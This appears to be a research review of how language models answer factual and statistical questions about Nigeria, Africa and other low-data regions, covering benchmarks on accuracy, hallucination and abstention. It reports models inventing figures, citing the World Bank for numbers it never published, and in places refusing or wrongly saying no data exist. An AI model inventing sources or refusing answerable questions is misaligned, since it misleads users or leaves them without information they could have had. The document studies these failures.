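A model may get a Nigerian statistic wrong because it never learned the number, or because it learned the number in English and fails when asked in Yorùbá. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test to tell these causes apart.

Native speakers and statistics experts at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions about the country in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, and translated them into English. Most ask for a number, such as a fertility rate. The team took the correct answers from official statistics, 81 of them from the 2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey. They also asked the same questions about the United Kingdom and the United States, so each of the eight models tested received 1,500 items (100 questions in five languages about three countries). Claude Opus 5, one of the eight, also graded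 the models' answers.

These are the average percentages of correct answers across all eight models:

| Language of the question | US | UK | Nigeria | Nigeria as a share of UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2 | 49.2 | 20.1 | 41% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 44.2 | 44.9 | 17.5 | 39% |
| Hausa | 35.1 | 35.2 | 15.1 | 43% |
| Igbo | 33.5 | 34.2 | 13.2 | 39% |
| Yorùbá | 26.6 | 27.5 | 11.2 | 41% |

The score drops 29 points when questions in English are about Nigeria instead of the UK. It drops another 9 points when the questions about Nigeria are in Yorùbá instead of English. Most of the failures on Nigerian questions therefore come from missing knowledge rather than the language.

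The effects of country and language roughly multiply. In English, the models got 41 percent as many answers right for Nigeria as for the UK. On UK questions, they got 56 percent as many right in Yorùbá as in English. Multiplying the UK score in English, 49.2, by both percentages gives about 11, which is the score for Nigeria in Yorùbá. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowers the Nigerian score by fewer points than the UK score because the Nigerian score starts lower.

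Afolabi and colleagues also kept the questions in the Nigerian languages but let the models answer in English. Average accuracy changed by less than 2 points in every language, so the models' difficulty was not in writing answers in those languages. The models got nearly twice as many Nigerian questions right when the questions were in English, so they had learned some facts that they failed to give when asked in Yorùbá. The researchers therefore go a little too far when they conclude that a model which fails on a Nigerian fact in Yorùbá does not know it.

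On the Nigeria questions in English, Grok 4.6 scored highest at 29 percent, and GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 each scored 28. The highest Nigeria score in any language was 31 percent, by GPT-5.6 in Igbo. The same three models scored between 66 and 79 percent on the UK and US questions. With only 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so the order of the top three could be chance, but the gap between countries is much too large to be.

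Training a model on Nigerian languages did not supply the statistics. N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1, two small models adapted to African languages, scored 15 and 11 percent in English. N-ATLaS had about as much training data in Igbo as in Hausa, but it scored half as high in Igbo.

Even 20 percent overstates how often the models give correct figures for Nigeria, because eleven of the questions are about the statistical system, such as what TFR (total fertility rate) stands for. Across all five languages, the models got 59.8 percent of these right, compared with 8.6 percent of the questions from the 2024 survey. The average for the other 89 questions, which all have numerical answers, is about 10 percent.

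### The same gap in 54 African countries

Afolabi and colleagues built 6,689 English questions covering every African country and gave them to Claude Opus 5. It got 96 percent right on culture and 98 percent on politics, but 26 percent on statistics. A test limited to capitals, leaders and landmarks would have overstated the model's knowledge of Africa.

Country scores, which combine all three subjects, range from 28.8 percent for Chad to 58.4 percent for Morocco, with the DRC near the bottom at 31.2 percent. A recent census does not seem to raise a country's score much. Botswana, which held a census in 2022, scored 33.6 percent, while Somalia, which has not held one for at least 40 years, scored 41.6 percent. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that models are more accurate about countries with better data.

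The researchers attribute the errors to models training mostly on running prose, while the figures, though public, appear in tables inside PDF reports. A model would be unlikely to learn a number that appears once in a survey table and never in a news article. If they are right, letting a model search the tables should help more than training it on more text.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The team argues that the age of the data is not the problem, because the models did no better on the 2006 census (9.2 percent) than on the 2024 survey, but only three questions concern that census. The team also cites LocalBench, a test about US counties, on which models got 56.8 percent of narrative questions right but fewer than 15.5 percent of numerical ones. This suggests that numbers are hard for models everywhere. However, British and American statistics also come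 in tables, so the explanation works only if other websites repeat those numbers in prose more often than they repeat Nigerian numbers. Afolabi and colleagues propose training a model on the Nigerian tables to see whether its score rises, but nobody has done this yet.

The models also got about half of the UK and US questions wrong. In the IMF's StatGPT test, ChatGPT also often gave wrong growth rates for rich countries. Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial* describes how a group at the British market research body MRS asked several chatbots about the UK's GDP in 1973. All the answers were plausible in size, but few were right, and no chatbot was right repeatedly. A user in a rich country can at least check such an answer easily.

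### What a low score leaves out

*NaijaFacts* counted refusals and empty answers as wrong, so a score of 20 percent does not mean that the models gave false figures 80 percent of the time. A model that replied "I don't know" got the same mark as one that invented a number, as on most of the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised. The instructions also told the models to give only the answer, and "just the number" if it was numerical, which left little room for a caveat, a source or a range. The published results do not separate refusals from wrong figures, but the team has released the individual answers, so someone could count each type.

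The 54-country test also left out missing statistics by design. The researchers' software fetched values from the World Bank and the Demographic and Health Surveys, and they dropped any question whose value was missing or ambiguous. Most countries had 125 questions, but Chad had 118, and Eritrea and the Central African Republic had 119 each. Some of the dropped questions might have shown whether a model would answer that no figure exists.

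Five of the Nigerian questions come close to such a test. They are about a census planned for 2023, but they ask about its design, such as the sections of the questionnaire. Nigeria has not held a census since 2006, so asking how many people the 2023 census counted would have tested how a model handles a missing statistic.

Some of the "correct" answers may themselves be modelled estimates. If a question used the World Bank's yearly population series for the DRC, a model would be marked right for repeating a projection, and could be marked wrong for giving the US Census Bureau's figure or an older UN one. The marking allowed for rounding but gave no partial credit, so a near miss scored the same as a number ten times too large.

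### How far off the figures are

An earlier test measured the size of the errors. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models released in 2023 for 11 statistics, including population, unemployment and maternal mortality, in about 200 countries. They compared each answer *a* with the World Bank's figure *b*:

error = |*a* − *b*| / max(*a*, *b*).

If the World Bank's population figure is 100 million, an answer of 50 million has an error of 0.5, and so does an answer of 200 million. The error never exceeds 1. For each average error, the right-hand columns below show an answer that is too low by that amount and one that is too high.

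| Countries | Average error | If too low | If too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.316 | 32% below | 46% above |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.461 | 46% below | 86% above |
| High-income | 0.346 | 35% below | 53% above |
| Low-income | 0.480 | 48% below | 92% above |

The 15 countries with the smallest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the largest were all low-income. The gap is wider with medians than with averages, and medians are hardly affected by a few wild answers, such as numbers ten times too small. In a version without GPT-4, the median error was 0.19 for North America and 0.46 for sub-Saharan Africa.

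Some of this error may come from disagreement between sources, though that can explain only part of the error on population. A model that gave the lowest published estimate of the DRC's population in 2020, 73 million, instead of the UN's 96 million would have an error of 0.24. Disagreement could explain more of the error on maternal mortality. WHO's central estimate for Somalia is 563 deaths per 100,000 births, but its range extends down to 244, and a model that answered 244 would have an error of 0.57.

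The models sometimes attributed a number to a source that had never published it. In 650 answers that mentioned the World Bank, the average error against the World Bank's own data was 0.465, so citing it made an answer no more reliable. One answer was about a tenth of the correct figure.

When a Cohere model could retrieve documents from the internet, its average error fell from 0.416 to 0.231, and the gap between the best and worst income groups fell from 0.15 to 0.02. This was only one model, but the result is consistent with the idea that models can find published figures more easily than they can recall them.

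Moayeri and colleagues also asked each question five times to see whether answers varied more for countries where the model was less accurate. The correlation between variation and error was 0.75 for population, 0.16 for maternal mortality and about zero for output per worker. Repeated sampling, which faithful uncertainty relies on, would therefore have helped detect errors in the population figures but been almost no help with the other two statistics.

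The study extracted a number from 89 percent of the answers and left out the rest, most of which contained no usable number. It also used only countries with World Bank data. Its averages therefore measure how far off a model is when it gives a figure for a statistic the World Bank publishes, but not whether the model should have given a figure.

Newer models still do worse on poorer regions. *ListQA* (2026), a test of questions whose answers are lists of facts, found that every model family and size scored lowest on African and Asian content. But a country's income is only a rough guide to how accurate models are. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), which had models predict survey results, income per head explained 11 to 27 percent of the variation in error between countries.

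### Rumours about North Korea

Little reliable information leaves North Korea, and false stories about the country spread widely. Cho, Cho and Seo (2025), in *Hermit Kingdom Through the Lens of Multiple Perspectives*, tested five models on seven false rumours and six little-known facts that were true or partly true. They accessed the models in March 2024 and asked about each topic five times, in English, Chinese or Korean. The table gives the percentage of accurate answers, followed by the percentage of refusals.

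| Model | English | Chinese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 57 / 5 | 55 / 0 | 45 / 12 |
| Gemini | 46 / 40 | 31 / 42 | 40 / 38 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75 / 8 | 57 / 0 | 72 / 0 |
| Qwen-72B | not tested | 78 / 0 | not tested |
| Solar Mini | not tested | not tested | 66 / 2 |

A user could therefore get a different account of North Korea by switching language or model. The models generally did worse on the rumours than on the little-known facts. In English, ChatGPT-3.5 was right 83 percent of the time on the facts and 34 percent on the rumours. Answers still repeated rumours that three prominent North Koreans had died, including one that the singer Hyon Song Wol had been executed, although she visited South Korea in 2018. Cho and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained many more reports of the rumours than corrections. Models could repeat a projection for the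 same reason if it appears on hundreds of websites and few explain it.

The researchers made the task harder than an ordinary question by introducing each rumour with "Apparently" and each true fact with "I heard", to tempt the models into agreeing with the rumours and doubting the facts. The study covered only 13 topics and tested models from early 2024, so its exact percentages are weak evidence of how current assistants perform.

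The study also shows that a consistent answer is not necessarily a good one. In English, Gemini gave the same type of response all five times it was asked about each of the seven rumours. It was right about two, refused to discuss four, and was wrong or undecided about the other.

Cho and colleagues argue against frequent refusals because users may conclude that nobody can know anything about North Korea and stop trying to learn. They have no user data to support this and say it needs more research. The concern applies most to refusals that come without an explanation.

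All 13 topics had answers that an expert could verify. Some of the hardest questions about North Korea concern quantities that nobody outside the country can check, and the study did not include them.

### Whether models invent more in some languages

The Nigerian results might suggest that models make things up more often in languages with little text online. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, found no such pattern. They put 51,133 questions in 30 languages to 11 small open models and trained another model to detect false passages in the answers. Since the detector makes mistakes, they corrected its count:

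estimated rate = *P* × *H* / (*R* × *N*),

where *H* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the detector flagged, *N* is the number of tokens in all the answers, *P* is the share of flagged tokens that are really false, and *R* is the share of false tokens that the detector finds. Suppose it flags 1,000 tokens out of 10,000, with *P* at 0.6 and *R* at 0.75. The estimate is 600/0.75, or 800 false tokens, which is 8 percent.

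The models averaged between 7 and 12 percent false tokens in their answers. The rate was lowest in Sindhi, at 5.8 percent, even though the language has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, and highest in Hebrew, at 16.8 percent. Across the 30 languages, the rate did not correlate with the amount of text online. Models wrote longer answers in the languages they handled best, so those answers had more false tokens in total but not a larger share.

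*Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) compared biographies that models wrote in 19 languages with Wikipedia. It found that hallucination rates varied, especially between languages with a lot of text online and those with little.

Differences in method may explain why the 2025 result seems so different from the Nigerian one. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues wrote the questions for each language from that language's Wikipedia, so the questions differed between languages. *NaijaFacts* used the same questions in each language, which makes it the better test of whether language matters. The 2025 study also counted false tokens rather than wrong answers. If a 50-token reply about Nigeria's fertility contains a false rate that takes up 3 tokens, only 6 percent of the reply is false, but the user has the wrong statistic. People checked the detector's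 test data in only five languages, all with plenty of text online, so the estimates for languages such as Sindhi are less certain.

### When looking things up makes a model hesitate

Retrieval nearly removed the gap between rich and poor countries for one model in *WorldBench*. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (Coelho, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result. It tested three models on 600 news statements, 100 from each of six regions, half of them true and half false. The models had to label each statement "true", "false" or "unclear", working from memory, with a Wikipedia lookup tool, or with the full text of the right news article.

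With the right article, accuracy was at least 97 percent in every region. With Wikipedia, it fell below the score from memory for all three models, and sharply for two of them. The researchers counted "unclear" as wrong, however, and their totals show that this accounts for most of the fall:

| Model and set-up | Accuracy, with "unclear" as wrong | Share given a verdict of true or false | Accuracy of those verdicts |
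|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, memory | 65% | 69% | 94% |
| GPT-4o, Wikipedia | 33% | 34% | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, memory | 85% | 92% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Wikipedia | 49% | 53% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3, memory | 82% | 99% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3, Wikipedia | 80% | 96% | 84% |

When the models looked things up, GPT-4o and Claude gave verdicts much less often, but the verdicts were no less reliable. Llama had the best accuracy with Wikipedia, but it gave 95 wrong verdicts, compared with 7 from GPT-4o. If each right verdict earned one point and each wrong one lost nine, GPT-4o would average 0.22 points per statement and Llama −0.62.

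From memory, Claude correctly judged 66 percent of African statements and 97 percent of North American ones. With Wikipedia, the regional gap remained and those figures fell to 24 and 74 percent. The published totals don't show how many of the African failures were "unclear" verdicts, so the models may have been wrong more often about Africa, or only more hesitant. Wikipedia may also have less coverage of African news. If so, "unclear" would be a reasonable verdict on the evidence the models found, even though fact-checkers or journalists had settled the question elsewhere.

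An assistant searching for a Nigerian fertility rate needs the survey report, which a general encyclopedia may not contain. If the assistant finds nothing, it can't tell from that alone whether the statistic is missing or it looked in the wrong place.

### No test yet of figures known to be absent

Nobody appears to have published a test in 2026 of how models respond when asked for national statistics known not to exist. General abstention benchmarks include many kinds of unanswerable question, and *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on invented terms, but an invented term is easier to doubt than a population figure for a real country.

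In *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, Hung (2026) asked Llama-3 8B for eight measures of AI activity in 2025, such as private investment in AI or the computing power used to train models, for each of 213 countries and territories. Of the 1,704 answers, 44 percent stated that the model had no data or that no reliable source existed. About 194 answers, or 11 percent, gave a number. Most of the rest discussed the subject without giving a figure.

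Hung treated the refusals as gaps in the model's knowledge because the figures were in a database. But Meta released Llama-3 8B in 2024, so the model could not have learned any figure for 2025. "I do not have access to this data" was the right reply, and the 194 numbers, which Hung did not check, were at best guesses or older values. A reply that no reliable source existed would have been wrong wherever the database had a figure, so a better test would mark it separately from "I don't know".

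The format of the answer can also determine whether a model invents something. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed 13 models a social media post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies, and asked what people were saying about it, so any description of their views had to be invented. When GPT-5.5 could answer in ordinary sentences, it invented a reaction in 2 percent of trials. When it had to fill in a form with a required field for the public mood, it invented one in all 40 trials. When the form included an "insufficient evidence" option, GPT-5.5 never invented a reaction, but all nine open models tested still did so in at least 60 percent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 always refused to fill in the form when it lacked that option.

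In a second task, Usman asked GPT-5.5 for a quotation from a customer whose phone call nobody had transcribed, and for the customer's mood, chosen from a fixed list. GPT-5.5 wrote that no quote was available, which it could do because the field accepted any text, but it picked a mood every time. The answer-only instruction in *NaijaFacts* is more like the quotation field, since a model could still have typed "unknown", while a spreadsheet column that accepts only numbers is more like the fixed list. Usman did not test numerical fields, but a developer who asks a model to fill a column with district populations should let it leave a cell empty and record why.

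A test of how models answer questions about missing statistics would not be hard to start. *wdiexplorer* (2025), a software package for exploring World Bank data, lists the countries and years without values for any indicator. In its air pollution example, Aruba and the Cayman Islands have no value for any of 65 years. Gaps in local statistics would supply many more questions. According to *OpenHamoye* (2026), Nigeria publishes poverty and labour statistics for its states, but almost nothing systematic for its 774 local government areas. Test designers would still have to check each gap with the national statistical office, which may have figures that the World Bank lacks.

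## Whether a model can tell a missing statistic from one it never learned

No one has built a test from missing statistics yet, so the evidence comes from tests of two related skills, abstaining when a question has no answer and admitting ignorance of a fact that somebody has recorded. The best models improved sharply at the second skill during 2026. This is limited evidence that they can recognize a missing statistic, because a model can judge its own memory well and still not know whether anyone measured the quantity.

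### Why confidence does not separate the two

A model's confidence in a number depends largely on how often and how consistently the number appeared in its training text. The table applies this to four questions. Its middle columns are inferences from how training works, not test results.

| Question | Figures in the training text | Answers if asked ten times | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|---|
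| Japan's population | Very many, mostly in agreement | Nearly all the same | Yes |
| The DRC's population in 2026 | Very many copies of one UN projection | Nearly all the same | No |
| Botswana's population in the 2022 census | Few, mixed with an older estimate | Varied | Yes |
| The poverty rate in one Nigerian local government area | Almost none | Varied | Probably not |

A model that abstains whenever its answers vary will abstain on both Botswana and the Nigerian area, although a search would find the first figure and probably not the second. It will also state the Congolese projection with no more qualification than the Japanese figure.

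To tell a missing statistic from one it never learned, a model needs other information, such as the fact that the last Congolese census was in 1984. It may well have learned that fact, but it can produce a population figure without using it. For a small district, such information may not be written anywhere, since people rarely write about surveys that did not happen.

### Questions with unknown answers

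*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Its main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Abstention can include a caveat or a partial answer, so a response such as "The UN projects 116.5 million, but nobody has counted since 1984" would probably count.

The benchmark sorts questions by why they have no answer. Some lack a detail, such as the weight of a dog that needs medicine. Others rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion, or concern events after the model's training. A question about a missing statistic best fits the category "Answer Unknown", for questions that have no documented, commonly agreed answer, even if the user supplies more detail. Such a question can also rest on a false premise, as when a user asks for the US unemployment rate for October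 2025.

Leading models did fairly well only in the "Answer Unknown" category. They scored nearly perfectly on one of its datasets, but almost never abstained on a set of medical questions that left out facts about the patient. Larger Llama models abstained about as often as smaller ones.

The good result may not carry over to statistics, because many questions with unknown answers are easy to recognise. A later benchmark that draws on some of the same datasets includes "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?", where the date shows that nobody can know the answer yet. But "What was the population of the DRC in 2020?" is worded just like the same question about Botswana, so a model can't tell from the wording which statistic is missing.

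Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, were worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention was 24 percent lower on average in the reasoning models. Their working often contained expressions of uncertainty, but they still gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer generally made abstention even worse.

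The 24 percent figure rests on two open models from early 2025, and newer results do not repeat it. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Without web search, the models abstained on these shares of the questions with unknown answers:

| Model | Type | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
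| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 65.8% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 65.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | Ordinary | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Ordinary | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Reasoning | 64.4% |

The two Qwen models come closest to a fair comparison, and their scores differ by less than half a point. With only about 140 such questions, each score has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the test could have missed a modest effect but probably not a large one. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high lowered its abstention rate across all categories only from 46.6 to 45.4 percent.

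Newer models were no better. They gave a definite answer to about a third of the questions that nobody can answer, although Xie and colleagues did not test the strongest models of 2026.

### Signs of an unsolvable problem inside the model

A model that answers an unanswerable question may still have detected that something was wrong with the question. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for this in five small open reasoning models in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. They used maths problems that other researchers had made unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary condition. One problem was to evaluate an expression containing an undefined operation.

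The models had instructions to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but the weakest did so for only 17 percent of the unsolvable problems and the strongest for 54 percent. In the other cases, a model either invented the missing detail or repeated the same reasoning until it reached its length limit.

Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed attempts and asked the model why the problem had no solution. In many cases it gave the correct reason. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from a model's internal activations whether a problem was solvable. By the end of the reasoning, most probes were right more than 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the researchers used this signal to prompt the models to abstain, abstention rose to between 61 and 78 percent, and accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5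 points.

For maths, then, much of the failure is in turning an internal signal that a problem is unsolvable into an answer, and developers can work on that. But the unsolvable problems were made by altering ordinary ones, so some of the probes' success may come from detecting traces of the editing.

It is less clear that a similar signal exists for missing statistics. When a maths problem has a deleted condition, a careful reader can find the flaw from the problem alone. But a question about the Congolese population is well formed, and detecting that the statistic is missing requires some knowledge of the history of Congolese censuses.

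Researchers could look for the signal in the same way. They would ask the model for the populations of countries with and without a recent census, train a probe to tell the two groups apart using some of the countries, and test it on the rest. They would have to match the groups by income and region, or the probe might learn only to recognise poor countries. A probe that passed this test would show that the model holds usable information about what people have measured.

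### What the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate measures

Models have recently improved most at admitting when they don't know a recorded fact. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measures this with a test first described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used software to write 6,000 difficult questions from authoritative sources, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Models take the test without search tools and are told that abstaining is better than answering wrongly.

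One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong. A reply that the model is not certain counts as not attempted. The test then calculates

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model gets right and measures how often it answers the rest wrongly. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 10 wrong and 2 partly right, and does not attempt the other 28. Its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25 percent, although only 10 of the 72 answers it gave were wrong.

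A model can therefore lower its rate to zero by never answering. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Because a model can lower its rate this way, the company also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer is one version of the penalty that Kalai and colleagues recommend.

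Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 in October 2026. According to its methodology, the company removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already published, added new ones, and reduced the total to 3,000. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

The table shows each hallucination rate alongside accuracy. The 2025 results come from Jackson and colleagues, the September 2026 results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and the version 1.1 results, as of the start of November, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. An asterisk marks a value calculated for this report from the published scores.

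| Version | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 81% | 49 |
| 1 | Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 26% | 22 |
| 1 | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 63% | 51% | 19 |
| 1 | Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) | 50% | 15% | 8 |
| 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69%* | 22 |
| 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59%* | 11% | 5 |
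| 1.1 | Gemini 4 Argon | at most about 48%* | 4% | 2 to 4 |

The calculated values follow from the definitions. If *c* is accuracy, *h* the hallucination rate and *N* the net score, all as fractions, then *N* = *c* − *h*(1 − *c*), so

*c* = (*N* + *h*) / (1 + *h*).

Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11 percent give an accuracy of (0.54 + 0.11)/1.11, or about 59 percent. Third place on net score was 46 and Argon ranked below that, so Argon's accuracy was at most about (0.46 + 0.04)/1.04, or 48 percent.

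Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, but Fable 5.1 gives at least 20 more right answers per 100 questions, along with about 20 more wrong ones. A user who can easily check the answers might prefer Fable 5.1, while one who can't would be safer with Argon or Carbon. Carbon has the highest net score, at 54 to Fable 5.1's 46. At the end of October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) described Carbon as available only to selected users, so few people had used it yet.

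Argon's hallucination rate was 15 percent on the old questions and 4 percent on the new ones. Unless Google changed the model in between, the difference comes from the questions and the marking. The 4 percent rate was measured on one set of questions and may not hold for others, such as questions about fertility rates in Chad.

### A published answer behind every question

Every question in AA-Omniscience has one published answer, and Jackson and colleagues removed questions that they judged ambiguous. When a model abstains, the answer therefore exists and the model has not learned it. This means the benchmark can't test whether a model can tell a missing statistic from one it never learned, and *NaijaFacts* has the same limit.

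This limits what we can conclude from the 4 percent. A model like Argon would probably say that it does not know the poverty rate in a Nigerian local government area. This is much better than inventing a number, but the user still has to find out whether to keep looking. The same model could give the UN projection for the Congolese population without expressing doubt, because its skill is in recognizing when it has no firm answer, and here it has one.

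The marking could hide a relevant error. If a model replied that nobody had ever measured the heating value of coal coke, the grader might mark the reply "not attempted", as it would an honest admission of ignorance, and the model would lose no points for a false statement.

### How many right answers caution costs

For statistics a model never learned, its usefulness depends on how many right answers it gives up to avoid wrong ones. That tradeoff depends on discrimination, not calibration. Researchers usually measure discrimination by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC).

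The AUROC is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence. Suppose a model's three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and its two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

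Yona and colleagues gathered AUROC figures from earlier studies and found that most fell between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. In one study, the average was 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 scored at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored between 0.68 and 0.72 on the facts in biographies.

They then simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25 percent of the time, and asked what it would take to cut its errors to 5 percent by abstaining on the least certain answers. At an AUROC of 0.71, the model has to discard 52 percent of its right answers. Here are their results for 1,000 questions, if we take the 5 percent as a share of the answers the model still gives:

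| AUROC | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 750 | 250 | 0 |
| 0.71 | 360 | 19 | 390 (52%) |
| 0.85 | 540 | 28 | 210 (about 28%) |
| 0.95 | at least 712 | about 38 | fewer than 38 (under 5%) |

At 0.71, the model abstains on 621 questions, most of which it would have answered correctly. For someone asking about Nigerian statistics, many of those abstentions would be on figures the model had learned.

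Yona and colleagues use these figures as part of the evidence for their conjecture that models may never perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. They also argue that models have become more reliable mostly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognising what they don't know.

### Whether the late-2026 results weaken the conjecture

Carbon gives about 59 right and 5 wrong answers per 100 questions, which allows a rough check. Nobody has published how many it would get right if it had to answer everything, so the table uses three assumptions. If a model's only confidence score is its decision to answer or abstain, AUROC is the average of the share of right answers it keeps and the share of errors it avoids.

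| Right if it answered everything (assumed) | Right answers discarded | Errors avoided | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 6% | 88% | 0.91 |
| 68% | 14% | 86% | 0.86 |
| 75% | 22% | 82% | 0.80 |

The middle assumption matches the accuracy of Fable 5.1, the best on the test, and puts Carbon slightly above the range that Yona and colleagues found. Even the most pessimistic row puts it near the top of that range. That row starts from the same 25 percent error rate as their simulation and ends with about 7 percent of answers wrong, losing 22 percent of right answers instead of 52. The older figures come largely from models of the GPT-4 generation, and caution now seems to lose far fewer right answers than 0.71 implies.

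Most of Argon's advantage over GPT-5 comes from abstaining when it would have been wrong, which is a counterexample to the claim that models improve mostly by learning more facts. On version 1 of the test, GPT-5 had a net score of about −10 in 2025, and GPT-6 Astra and Argon scored 43 and 42 in September 2026. If GPT-5 had known as much as Astra but still guessed as readily when it didn't know, it would have scored 63 − 0.81 × 37, or 33. More knowledge explains about four-fifths of the difference between GPT-5 and Astra, or about two-thirds if we change the hallucination rate first. By the same calculations, knowledge explains only a quarter to two-fifths of the difference between GPT-5 and Argon.

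The conjecture itself could still be true, because it concerns perfect separation, and Carbon still gives some wrong answers and probably withholds some right ones. Argon also seems to lose some right answers through its caution. Its accuracy on version 1 was 5 points lower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an older Google model, which would be odd if Argon had withheld only wrong answers.

### What search does to abstention

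Since memory cannot settle whether a statistic exists, an assistant could look it up. Xie and colleagues ran their nine models with and without a search tool, which by default searched a copy of Wikipedia. They report that search raised accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0 percent and lowered abstention on unanswerable ones by 12.8 percent. Both are relative changes. In absolute terms, abstention fell by 7 points:

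| Average score | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to answerable questions | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Abstention, all unanswerable questions | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Abstention, unknown answers only | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| Abstention, unknown answers only, without Hermes3-3B | 63.1% | 63.5% |

Hermes3-3B, a small open model, accounts for the whole fall in abstention on questions with unknown answers. It abstained on 80.5 percent of them when it worked from memory and on 35.6 percent when it could search. The last row is calculated from the scores of the other eight models. Without Hermes3-3B, abstention across all unanswerable questions also falls much less, from 52.7 to 50.2 percent. For most models, search did little harm on the questions most like a missing statistic, and it helped a great deal on questions that had answers.

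When Xie and colleagues let o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy on answerable questions rose most with the first search and stopped improving after about seven. But the more it searched, the less often it abstained on unanswerable questions.

By contrast, in the fact-checking study by Coelho and colleagues, access to Wikipedia made two of the three models much more hesitant, perhaps because they often found nothing relevant. Search seems to make a model more hesitant when it returns nothing useful, and more willing to answer when it returns something that looks like an answer.

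The search results therefore matter more than whether the model searches. Xie and colleagues found that models abstained much more often when the results included **negative evidence**, meaning text that says the answer is unknown or the question is flawed. The notice from the Bureau of Labor Statistics is negative evidence for the October 2025 unemployment rate. For the Congolese population, a search for "DRC population 2026" will mostly return copies of the projection. An assistant that also searches for "DRC last census" should find that it was in 1984, and has a better chance of describing the figure correctly.

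Often there will be no evidence that a statistic doesn't exist, because statistical offices are more likely to announce a cancelled survey than to list everything they have never measured.

### Wrongly saying that no data exist

Training and prompts that encourage models to say "nobody has measured this" will lead some models to say it about figures that exist. A user can check a wrong number against another source, but a user who believes no figure exists has little reason to look for one.

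The only direct evidence is weak and comes from the audit in which Hung asked Llama-3 8B for eight measures of AI activity in each country. The model reported no data in 44 percent of its answers, but the share of false denials could be far lower. The 44 percent includes not only replies such as "This information is not publicly available" but also replies such as "I do not have access to this data", which can't be false denials because they don't claim that the data is unavailable to everyone.

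Even some of those may have been reasonable. Hung defines two of the eight measures, private investment in AI and the size of the AI workforce, as estimates. A reply that no reliable source exists for a small country's AI workforce is a judgement about the quality of an estimate, and it could be right.

Among the 30 countries with the most refusals, the largest group was from sub-Saharan Africa, followed by Latin America and the Caribbean. This fits the idea that models deny the existence of data more often for poorer regions. But Hung asked only eight questions about each country, so one or two answers could move a country far up or down the list. Angola was among the 30 countries with the most refusals and also among the 20 for which the model gave the most numbers. Bulgaria, Cyprus and Latvia were also among the 30 with the most refusals. The audit covers a single small model from 2024,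 and one person designed and ran it.

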